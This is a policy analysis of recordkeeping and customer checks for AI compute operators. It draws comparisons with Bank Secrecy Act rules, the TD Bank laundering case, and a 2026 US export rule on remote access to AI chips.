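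*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) quotes Justice Samuel Alito's warning in dissent that the decision would "send seismic waves through our Fourth Amendment doctrine". The decision's effect on job records is probably modest. The majority repeated *Carpenter*'s distinction between location data and bank records, and did not overrule *Miller*. A company that rents 10,000 accelerators makes a deliberate commercial purchase, and the bill reveals much less about anyone's private life than a phone does.

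Officials should, however, expect to need a warrant for the customer's code, data and trained models. The Supreme Court compared location history to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A company could say the same of a model it trains on rented chips.

Telemetry is harder to classify. The readings look like business records because the operator is measuring its own machines, but detailed readings can also reveal how a customer designs its models. The log of IP addresses in Commerce's 2024 proposal may be even more sensitive, because it can suggest where people are. If courts protected such data, officials would need a warrant even for a few hours of it.

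*Chatrie* also matters for searches that start without a suspect. A request to identify who was using particular machines on June 3 resembles a geofence request, although the answer will often be a single customer. A request for every customer that used more than 1,000 accelerators last year would cover many companies that nobody suspects. Such requests can multiply quickly, as geofence warrants to Google did, rising from 982 in 2018 to more than 11,000 in 2020.

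Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a concurring opinion that the police first asked for more data on all 19 phones and accepted fewer only because Google insisted. A compute operator might also resist broad requests, but customers shouldn't have to depend on that, so the rule should require investigators to say in advance how they will narrow a search.

In July 2025, Google moved location history from its servers to users' devices, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for the data. A recordkeeping rule would prevent a compute operator from protecting its customers' job records this way, so limits on access would matter more.

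### What a cloud provider may disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may be a bigger obstacle to compute examiners than the Constitution. It covers firms that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, as cloud providers generally do. These firms generally may not volunteer customer records to a government agency, though exceptions include customer consent and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The Act is less strict about disclosure to private parties, as long as the records do not include the contents of a customer's files or communications.

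Investigators can compel disclosure, but they need stronger legal process for more sensitive information. The table applies these rules to compute records.

| Record | What investigators would probably need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, login times and IP addresses | A subpoena, unless a court decides that a long login history deserves more protection |
| Hardware and amount of computation | A court order, based on specific facts that show the record is relevant to a criminal investigation |
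| Detailed telemetry | The same kind of court order, or a warrant if courts extend *Chatrie* |
| Code, data and trained models | A warrant |

A subpoena would therefore reach most of the customer record in the Commerce proposal, but perhaps not the names of beneficial owners. To learn the size of a customer's training run, an investigator would probably have to go to a judge. Investigators can also make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they renew the request, while they obtain the necessary legal process.

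Compute examiners have a more basic problem because they have no suspect and no specific facts to show a judge. Bank examiners can open a sample of customer files because the Right to Financial Privacy Act exempts bank supervision, but the Stored Communications Act has no similar exemption. A search modeled on section 314(a) would face the same difficulty, since even reporting a match would disclose that someone was a customer.

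Congress could solve both problems with an exemption that covers named officials and purposes. Without one, cloud providers could use their contracts to ask customers to consent to examinations. But customers might argue that their consent wasn't voluntary if every provider had to demand it.

An AI developer that runs its own cluster and sells no computing to the public would fall outside these provisions. It has no customers to protect, but it could demand the review that hotel owners won in *Patel*.

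### Choosing an examiner for compute operators

Most banks already had supervisors when Congress passed the BSA, so the Treasury could add new checks to existing examinations. The IRS's examination of MSBs is a closer precedent for compute operators, which have no general supervisor, because MSBs also lacked a federal bank supervisor. The main candidates to inspect compute operators' records are BIS, a new government office and accredited private auditors.

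BIS could start inspecting records soonest, because it understands the chips, has a 2026 rule on remote access to them, and already has authority under export control law to inspect the records of people subject to its rules. But that law wouldn't cover an American company that trains a model in the United States for its own use. BIS is also mainly an enforcement agency, so operators might treat every routine question as the start of an investigation. The IRS also conducts both routine examinations and investigations, so the 1983 limit on its examiners is a useful precedent.

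Commerce's recent use of export controls gives operators another reason for caution. In June 2026, the department restricted two Anthropic models after a report that users could bypass the safeguards on one of them, then lifted the restrictions by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues reported that Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI plan, complained that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". BIS could reduce this concern by publishing its examination procedures and keeping its examiners separate from the officials who decide on restrictions.

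A new office could cover domestic customers and in-house clusters, and Congress could limit its access to records from the start. It would need a new law and a budget, and it would have to compete with AI companies for engineers. The office could still be small, since Commerce's low estimate in 2024 was that its proposal would cover 25 providers, far fewer than the thousands of banks that federal agencies examine. It would have considerably more companies to examine if it also had to cover resellers.

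Private auditors could inspect the resellers' records. These auditors can specialize, and the Stored Communications Act makes it easier for a provider to show them customer records, at least if they don't pass the records to the government. A draft bill from two members of Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The bill doesn't cover compute operators as such, but an auditor checking a developer could also check the job records from the developer's in-house cluster.

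Auditors can't compel answers or impose penalties, and an auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. FinCEN's 2026 proposal would partly address this problem for banks by barring outside testers from doing other anti-money-laundering compliance work for the same firm. A compute rule could go further by having the government assign the auditors and repeat some of their tests. The government also examines banks itself rather than relying on audits alone.

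The best arrangement would probably be a small government office that examines the largest operators directly and accredits auditors to examine the rest. The BSA offers a precedent for sharing the work, since it lets the Treasury rely on state examinations of some financial firms. Until Congress creates such an office, BIS could examine the records that its export rules already cover.

Whoever inspects customer records should read them on the operator's own systems and copy only what is necessary to prove a violation. If an examiner took full copies from 25 operators, a single theft could expose the customers of nearly the whole industry.

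## The TD Bank case, and what bank records cost and achieve

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to run an inadequate compliance program, and to fail to file accurate currency transaction reports. The bank had plenty of information about the payments involved. But most of its payments never went through the software meant to flag suspicious ones, and staff often ignored the warnings they did receive.

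### What the bank did not monitor

Large banks use software that compares payments with a set of rules and alerts staff when a payment matches one. TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume out of this system between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The unmonitored payments totaled about $18.3 trillion and included most checks and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries payroll deposits and bill payments.

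The $18.3 trillion is the value of all the transactions the bank failed to check, not just the criminal ones. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, which is less than 0.01% of that amount.

Employees knew about the ACH gap by 2012. They proposed a scenario to cover it, but a senior manager rejected it, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). In 2017 an internal review again noted that nobody was monitoring domestic ACH payments. Later reviews wrongly stated that the software covered them, because nobody had tested which payments it screened. The bank began to fix the problem only after one of its regulators found out, more than a decade after the employees' proposal.

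The delay happened mainly because managers held compliance spending flat while the bank grew. FinCEN found that TD Bank spent an order of magnitude less on compliance than its peers.

### How the launderers used the bank

Da Ying Sze ran a network that laundered about $650 million in drug money and other illicit cash from 2016 to 2021, more than $400 million of it through TD Bank. The network deposited cash at about 100 branches, in accounts held by shell companies and associates, then moved the money out by check and wire. Sze also gave at least $57,000 in gift cards to employees of financial institutions in 2020 and 2021.

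TD Bank filed currency transaction reports on these deposits, but according to FinCEN, more than 500 of the reports, covering over $400 million, failed to identify Sze as the person at the counter. Employees knew who he was but often named only the account holder, who in many cases was not there. At least once, an employee accepted a photo of the account holder's identification on Sze's phone. The false reports led investigators to spend time on the wrong people.

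Branch staff also sent internal warnings about the network, until a compliance manager told them to stop for six months because an investigation was already under way. In 2020, an internal report showed that a clothing company linked to Sze was moving $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter. The head of BSA compliance responded only by asking to receive the report quarterly instead of monthly.

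In another case, a branch employee took bribes to open accounts, many of them for shell companies, and handed over debit cards that others used to withdraw cash in Colombia. Another group of customers told the bank that their annual sales would not exceed $1 million, then moved more than $1 billion in about nine months. The bank had their estimate on file but didn't act on the difference until investigators asked about the customers.

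ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that TD Bank agreed to pay about $1.88 billion to the Justice Department, $1.3 billion to FinCEN, $450 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and $123.5 million to the Federal Reserve. The agencies credited some of these payments against others. If the Federal Reserve's penalty was credited in full against the others, the total is about $3.1 billion, or roughly 16 months of profit at the bank's 2023 rate. FinCEN's penalty could be this large because the law allows up to $69,733 for each day a bank lacks an adequate program, plus a separate penalty for each missing or false report.

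### Bad records and unread records

The table sorts some of the bank's failures by whether the information was wrong or whether staff failed to use it.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The monitoring software did not screen domestic ACH payments | Failure to look |
| Managers "paused" a scenario for large business cash deposits in 2011, and it stayed off for at least ten years | Failure to look |
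| An alert for Zelle, a payment app, required $10,000 in incoming transfers within five business days, although Zelle's limit was $2,500 a day | Failure to look properly |
| Cash reports named the account holder instead of Sze | False record |
| In June 2023, about 7% of outgoing international wires had "US" as the destination country | Wrong record |
| Until April 2021, customers could exchange cash for an official bank check with no entry in their account statements | Incomplete record |
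| More than 4,000 cash reports reached FinCEN weeks late | Late report |

The great majority of the money TD Bank paid in penalties was for failing to look at its own records. FinCEN penalized the bank for failures in its compliance program and reporting, and did not charge it with breaking the five-year retention rule or the $3,000 payment rule. If a compute rule required only recordkeeping, an operator could comply while ignoring its records as thoroughly as TD Bank did.

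The false records covered much less money, but they did more direct harm to investigators. The error was also in the customer's name, which is the weakest part of a job record.

Compute operators should find some of the bank's other mistakes easier to avoid. TD Bank had no reliable way to compare the cash reports it had filed with the ones it should have filed. A company with 100,000 accelerators has 2.4 million accelerator-hours to account for each day, so the hours in its job records, plus idle time and maintenance, should add up to that total. The company could also automatically compare each customer's use with the amount the customer said it expected to need.

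The settlement depends on old records. TD Bank must hire a consultant to review transactions, starting with those from 2018, and report by April 2027 on which ones the bank should have flagged as suspicious. Under the five-year rule, the bank could ordinarily have deleted the record of a January 2018 wire in January 2023, 21 months before the settlement. This is a practical argument for keeping compute records for more than five years, because a failure of oversight can take longer than that to discover.

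### What compliance costs banks

The best detailed evidence on cost is in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO collected 2018 data from 11 banks and credit unions of different sizes and estimated what each spent on staff, software and outside vendors. The estimates exclude office space, computer depreciation and fines. Eleven institutions are too few to represent the whole industry, and the figures are now eight years old.

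| | Smallest institutions | Largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | Less than $50 million | More than $50 billion |
| New accounts in 2018 | Fewer than 200 each | Several hundred thousand |
| Direct cost of BSA compliance | $14,000 and $16,000 | $15 million and $21 million |
| Share of operating expenses | About 2% | About 0.6% |

The first three rows cover the two smallest and two largest institutions, and the last row gives averages for the three smallest and three largest. Large banks spent far more in total, but compliance took up a bigger share of small institutions' budgets.

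Identifying and checking customers accounted for 29% of the cost on average, reports for 28%, the compliance program for 18%, and software and general vendors for 17%. Four other duties, including keeping records of funds transfers and money orders, made up the remaining 8% or so, and each accounted for less than 5%. Recordkeeping actually costs somewhat more than this, because GAO counted software separately and treated identity records as part of customer checks. Still, most of the expense evidently comes from checking customers and reporting on them rather than from keeping payment records.

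Identity checks cost an average of $15 per new account, ranging from $5 to $44. Staff needed about half an hour for a personal account and more than an hour for a business account, where they often had to ask about beneficial owners. When the beneficial ownership rule took effect in 2018, one very large bank spent about $3.7 million preparing for it, while a small credit union that opened a single account for a company that year spent less than $100.

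These figures also leave out the burden on customers. The banks generally did not charge customers directly for compliance, but they limited access to some products and services they considered risky. A cloud provider might similarly turn away a startup in an unfamiliar country to avoid the paperwork.

### How often investigators use the reports

Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of roughly 167 million currency transaction reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023.

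That percentage somewhat understates use, because nine federal agencies have agreements to download the reports into their own systems. GAO obtained access data from five law enforcement agencies with internal systems. Including their data, agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. GAO did not study use by intelligence agencies.

The $10,000 threshold is a large part of the problem. The Treasury set it in 1972, and adjusted for inflation it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. A threshold that high would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. A compute threshold that nobody updates could also produce too many reports for anyone to read.

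Surveys of investigators are more favorable. In GAO's 2020 study, more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used BSA reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or expanding a case. Agencies with direct access searched FinCEN's database in about 133,000 cases in 2018, up 31% from 2014. Local police used it much less, and fewer than 1% of their agencies had direct access.

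The IRS says that almost 89% of its criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject who appeared in a BSA filing, and that 11.7% began with a filing. The lower figure is more informative, because finding a suspect's name in the database doesn't mean that the filing helped solve the case. More than 20 million currency reports are filed each year, so many people who run a cash business will have one on file. The IRS also specializes in financial crime, where these reports should be most useful.

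Investigators have found it hard to measure results. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that the Treasury and some agencies tracked figures such as how many reports led to investigations, but did not consistently share them with the firms that filed the reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) called for better Justice Department statistics. According to ABA Banking Journal, it found that law enforcement agencies largely didn't collect data on how they used the reports or how the reports affected cases. By the end of 2024, FinCEN still had no performance goals or measures specific to currency reports.

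Some of this is unavoidable, because a case usually draws on many sources and nobody can say what would have happened without one of them. But agencies could at least record how often they searched and what they did next.

### Records that stay at the bank

All these figures concern reports that firms sent to the government. There is much less evidence about the records that firms keep and hand over only when asked, although those are the closest model for job records. FinCEN can log searches of its own database, but investigators subpoena payment orders directly from banks.

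Some evidence suggests that investigators use these records heavily. In 2018, TD Bank had a backlog of about 3,000 overdue subpoena responses and investigations. GAO asked prosecutors whether BSA reports had given them a basis for obtaining other evidence, such as bank records under a subpoena. Those who used the reports said this had helped them win convictions and add charges or defendants. A report can thus point an investigator to the bank that has the fuller record.

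However, the backlog figure comes from one badly run bank, and the prosecutors were judging their own work. Neither the figure nor their assessment shows how many retained records investigators read, or how often those records changed the outcome of a case. A compute rule could collect this information from the start by requiring operators to log every official request and officials to record whether the answer helped.

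In June 2026, GAO reported that six federal agencies' searches of a different database, FinCEN's company ownership data, dropped sharply in October 2024 and generally remained low through March 2026. Three of the agencies left the pilot program. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the program and its March 2025 exemption of about 99% of the companies that had been required to report. Investigators have little reason to search a database that is missing most of the companies they care about.

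### The dispute over whether the system works

Advocates of compute rules often point to finance as a precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposed a worldwide system that could stop AI training runs above a set amount of computation. It included "know your customer" checks among the system's tools and named anti-money-laundering rules as one of the established models for its framework. Such comparisons make it easy to argue that customer checks succeeded in banking and so extend naturally to computing.

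The evidence doesn't support that step. Customer checks are established in banking, but nobody has measured how much laundering they prevent. Stopping dangerous training runs is also a harder goal than investigating crime. Many people would count it as a success if the BSA helped convict a launderer after he had moved $400 million, but a ban on very large training runs has failed once a developer completes one.

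Coin Center's objection to surveillance applies to the whole BSA system. The American Bankers Association, which represents the firms that pay for compliance, complains that banks file 20 million currency reports a year, with many boxes that law enforcement never reads. It wants a reporting threshold of at least $30,000 and more attention to suspicious activity. FinCEN's April 2026 program proposal might reduce costs but wouldn't change the currency reports.

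Defenders of the BSA reply that counting how many reports are opened doesn't measure deterrence. If criminals know that a large deposit creates a record, some will give up, and others will use slower and more expensive methods. Sze's gift cards and the bribes for shell company accounts suggest that launderers pay to get around identity checks. But the $57,000 Sze spent on gift cards was tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars he moved.

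Strict checks at one bank can also push criminals to another. One bank closed the accounts of a group of supposed precious metals companies in less than a month. The group started using TD Bank at about the same time and kept moving large sums through it for roughly a year. A developer with something to hide could likewise look for the laxest compute operator that can host a large job, so deterrence depends heavily on that operator's checks.

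The defenders' better argument is that records let investigators reconstruct events, even if nobody reads most of them, just as security footage is worth keeping even though nobody watches most of it. In the TD Bank case, surveillance footage showed Sze making deposits to other people's accounts, which exposed the false names in the bank's reports. Law enforcement agencies have told GAO that higher reporting thresholds would harm their investigations. Doubling both thresholds would have cut currency reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018.

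The case for keeping compute records is therefore stronger than the case for sending the government large numbers of reports. The case for keeping records rests on their low cost and their usefulness after something goes wrong, rather than on proof that similar records prevent crime.

### What a compute rule might cost

A rough estimate shows how the cost might compare with banking's. Suppose the rule covers 25 large operators, Commerce's low estimate for its 2024 proposal, and requires only identity checks and records. All the figures in the table are assumptions except the amount of telemetry, calculated earlier.

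| Item | Assumption | Annual cost per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff | Five people at $200,000 each | $1,000,000 |
| Identity checks | 1,000 new large customers at $500 each | $500,000 |
| Software | Development, maintenance and security | $1,000,000 |
| Storage | 252 terabytes of telemetry at $20 per terabyte per month | $60,000 |
| Total | | About $2.6 million |

The total for 25 operators would be about $64 million a year, excluding setup costs, and would rise in proportion to the number of operators. The estimate assumes that each identity check costs more than ten times the highest average in GAO's sample, because large computing customers may have complicated foreign ownership.

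Commerce's low estimate for its proposal was $271,000 a year, or less than $11,000 per provider. That per-provider figure is less than the smallest credit unions in GAO's sample each spent in 2018, when each opened fewer than 200 accounts. The proposed rule was narrower, covering only foreign customers, but Commerce's estimate still looks far too low.

If operators also had to monitor customers for suspicious behavior and report it, each operator's costs could approach those of a very large bank. At $21 million each, 25 operators would spend $525 million a year. Most of the difference between that and $64 million is the cost of deciding whether customers' behavior is suspicious.

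A national figure for banks is even less certain. If 50 very large banks spent $18 million each and 8,000 smaller institutions spent $15,000 each, the total would be about $1 billion in 2018 dollars. The real amount is surely higher, because this estimate assumes that mid-sized banks spend as little as tiny credit unions and leaves out money services businesses. Even compared with this low estimate, the recordkeeping rule for 25 operators would cost only about 6% as much. Nearly 90% of the banking total comes from the 50 largest banks, so the saving depends at least as much on keeping the duties narrow as on having few firms to regulate.

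Compliance would still take a larger share of small operators' revenue. At $2 an hour per accelerator, a fully rented cluster of 100,000 earns about $1.75 billion a year, so a compliance cost of $2.6 million is about 0.15% of revenue. A cluster of 1,000 earns about $17.5 million. If its operator could comply for $150,000, the cost would be nearly 0.9% of revenue, about six times the larger cluster's share.

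Exempting such small clusters would lose little if the main purpose is to track the largest training runs, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than nine years on 1,000 H100 chips at 34% utilization.

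## The 2026 export rule on remote access to AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on November 19, requires suppliers to get a license before they send advanced chips to a foreign data center that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. To find out whether they need one, suppliers have to ask data centers about their customers and keep a record of the answers. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is large enough to come under this export rule, although it is too small for the largest training runs.

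This is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and BIS considers comments afterwards. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). The rule follows an executive order in using "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI.

US rules already required a license to sell these chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were delivered elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement covers such companies' foreign subsidiaries, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand moved to data centers in nearby countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear on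 lists of the top ten importers of AI chips.

### The threshold of about 750 H100s

A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, a restricted company access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A restricted company is one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

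TPP is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about

1,000 × 16 = 16,000,

and the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is 16,000 either way (2,000 × 8 for 8-bit). TPP therefore avoids a problem with the cluster test in the 2023 executive order, whose result depended on the precision assumed. If a newer chip had three times the H100's TPP, 250 chips would reach the threshold.

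Renting 750 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million a year. At 34% utilization, they would take more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than those most proposals for compute records are meant to cover.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued in January 2025 and formally rescinded by the new rule, would have let exporters ship more than twice as much without a license. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the earlier allowance as 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The two limits are not directly comparable, because the old allowance renewed every year, while the new threshold counts all the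 computing power that a restricted company can access.

BIS adds up capacity at one data center or across "linked" ones, which share workloads or balance resources as a single system. The link can be purely digital, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by running 400 H100s in each of two buildings as one system. But a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of two unconnected companies stays below the threshold at both, much as someone might split a cash deposit between two banks.

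Lawyers differ in how they describe the count when a data center has several restricted customers. WilmerHale seems to add their access together, while the National Law Review describes a threshold for access by "a company". If ten unrelated Chinese companies rent 100 H100s each, the data center is above the threshold on the first reading and far below it on the second. On the first reading, the operator would have to keep a running total of all these customers' access.

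The list of restricted countries can also change. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Cambodia, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had removed it in February. An operator that recorded each customer's country could update its files automatically after every change, while one that recorded only "restricted" or "not restricted" would have to repeat its checks.

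### What suppliers must ask

Suppose an American company wants to ship 2,000 H100s to a data center in Japan.

1. The supplier asks the data center how it checks its customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls any of them, directly or indirectly.
2. The data center replies that one customer has a Chinese parent and will have access to 900 H100s. That is 14.4 million TPP, so the supplier applies for a license, and BIS decides the case on its merits. The license requirement appears to cover all 2,000 chips, even those for other customers, because it depends on which data center receives them.
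3. If the Chinese-owned customer will have access to only 500 H100s, the supplier can ship without a license. It must still tell the data center that going above the threshold later would require one.
4. In either case, the supplier keeps a record of what the data center told it.

The data center may refuse to answer, or may not know. The National Law Review calls this a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) applies that presumption if the supplier fails to resolve the red flag. Under any of these readings, a supplier that ships with incomplete information takes a serious risk.

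The export rule is therefore much stricter than the Travel Rule about missing information. It also gives data centers a commercial reason to check their customers, because they may not be able to buy more chips if they don't.

A supplier that has no reason to doubt the data center can presumably rely on a complete but false answer, as a bank can rely on a company's statement about its owners. But the supplier can't ignore obvious signs that the answer is false, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day points out.

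The ownership questions also cover more than the license test does. A Singapore startup with a Chinese investor who owns 10% does not have a Chinese parent in the ordinary sense, but the supplier would still have to learn about the investor. The export rule has no minimum stake like the 25% in the bank rule, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be broadening the definition of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. A data center might therefore have trouble knowing when its answer is complete.

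### Customers' customers and recommendation systems

A supplier can also need a license when no restricted company rents the chips. The rule covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. If a Korean AI developer rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese client, the supplier may still need a license.

To find this out, the data center's operator has to know whom the Korean developer works for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators this information. The developer may also have promised its client confidentiality.

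The rule has one exception based on how the chips are used. No license is needed if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS and the restricted company uses the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content to users. Online shops and social media companies run such systems. The exception doesn't cover a system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

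A customer can use the same accelerators to rank videos and train a language model on the same day. The supplier normally can't tell which task the chips are running, so its legal position may depend on what the customer says they are for.

### Rentals that began before the rule

A data center that already provides restricted companies with a "significant volume" of computing must obtain a license to continue by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date. Applying by then is apparently not enough. BIS does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period.

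The duty to get a license can fall on whoever owns or runs the data center, even if another company imported the chips. The rule has no exception for foreign data centers that American companies operate, according to WilmerHale. An American cloud provider with a data center in Ireland therefore has to know which customers there have Chinese parent companies.

BIS also argues that an older rule already prohibited some of these rentals. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says this rule always covered chips for a data center where such a company was the purchaser or remotely used more than half of the computing. BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

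Suppose a data center in Thailand has rented 1,200 of its 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company since it opened in 2025. If the supplier knew of the planned rental and had no license, BIS's view implies that the shipment was illegal. This part of BIS's argument would not apply if the data center had 10,000 H100s, because the 1,200 rented to the customer would then be only 12% of the computing power instead of 60%.

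*BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the idea that the prohibition already existed. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and companies built data centers on the understanding that they could rent to Chinese customers. BIS's position also makes the 90-day license less attractive, because an application could give BIS evidence of an earlier violation.

### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing

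BIS used to tell cloud companies, in guidance that WilmerHale quotes, that "[t]he service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). BIS reasoned that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. For example, when a Chinese company rents an H100 in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia.

The Remote Access Security Act would have settled the question by expressly extending export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the new authority. That support is awkward for BIS now, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacked the authority, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they already have.

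BIS's best argument is that it is still regulating the chips. Export controls have long depended on how a buyer will use an item, and the regulations define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in the item's end use or end user. BIS therefore treats a data center as making a "transfer" when it starts serving a large restricted customer, even though no hardware moves.

This works well for new shipments, where a supplier is plainly exporting something and BIS can attach conditions to the export. It works less well for chips that have been in a foreign data center for two years, where the only new event is a rental contract. It works even less well for the 90-day requirement, which applies to rentals already under way. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would grant relief from.

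A direct court challenge would be difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS relies on, exempts its export control functions from the usual provisions for judicial review of agency decisions. A company could argue that BIS had gone entirely beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, or wait for BIS to penalize it and raise the issue in its defense, but most companies would rather get a license.

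If a court rejected the rules on existing rentals, the customer checks might well survive, because suppliers make those checks before shipping, when BIS's authority is strongest.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. The press release also describes the rule as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, which plays down how much has changed.

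### Monthly reports for five countries

BIS also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. It identifies:

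- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date

If an American cloud provider receives 5,000 H100s at its data center in Malaysia on December 10, 2026, the supplier must report the shipment by January 4, 2027. BIS will then know that the provider has another 80 million TPP in Malaysia. It won't know which customers rent the chips unless the supplier lists them as end users, and many of them may not have signed up yet.

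Few companies ship AI chips to these five countries, and the shipments are large, so BIS should find its reports easier to read than FinCEN finds currency transaction reports. BIS could also add up the quantities and compare them with the chips it finds on an inspection. The reports would be most useful for detecting missing chips.

### The general record rules for exports

Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations covers the supplier's records and has much the same role in export control as the five-year retention rule has in the BSA. It applies broadly to people who take part in an export or a later transfer they know about, and to people abroad whom the regulations require to keep records. They must keep the contracts, invoices, correspondence, notes and financial records they make or receive in connection with the transaction.

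Firms must also keep these records for five years, but the period starts with the latest of several events, including the export, any later reexport or diversion that the firm knows about, and the end of the transaction. If a supplier ships chips to Japan in December 2026 and learns that the buyer reexported them to Vietnam in March 2029, it must keep the records until March 2034. The period for a bank's payment record does not restart when the money moves again.

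If the transaction ended on delivery and no later event extends the retention period, the supplier could discard its record of the data center's customer checks in December 2031, when the chips might still be running. A better rule for computing would start the period when the data center retires the chips, or at least require a new record whenever the data center's large customers change.

Part 762 is stricter than the BSA about the form of a record. Firms must keep originals or use a copying system that meets certain conditions. A digital system, for example, must preserve the first image of a document and log every change, including who made it and when. A similar log would be useful for job records, especially at developers that run their own clusters and have a reason to change figures that reflect badly on them.

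A firm must produce its records for inspection and copying when BIS, the customs service or another US agency asks. Once an agency has asked for a record, the firm can't destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years are over. Part 762 doesn't distinguish between examiners and investigators, so it lacks even the limited protection that the BSA gives bank customers.

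| Question | BSA payment record | Record of a data center's customer checks | Monthly report for five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record? | Each institution that handles the transfer | The chip supplier, using information from the data center | The supplier, which also sends it to BIS |
| What does one record cover? | One payment order | One data center and its customers | One month's shipments |
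| What triggers it? | A transfer of $3,000 or more | A shipment of advanced chips to a foreign data center | A shipment to a US-headquartered company in one of the five countries |
| What does it contain? | The parties, amount, date, instructions and recipient's institution | How the data center checks its customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them | The parties and their parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity and date |
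| How long does the firm keep it? | Five years | Five years from the latest of several events | The same |
| Who may read it? | Examiners, and investigators who use legal process | BIS and other US agencies, on request | BIS automatically, and other US agencies on request |

### No history of jobs

The customer checks record ownership, and the monthly reports record the number and power of the chips, but neither records what anyone did with them. A restricted company exceeds the threshold if it rents 800 H100s for a single day, which is 19,200 accelerator-hours, but not if it rents 700 for three years, which is about 18.4 million accelerator-hours.

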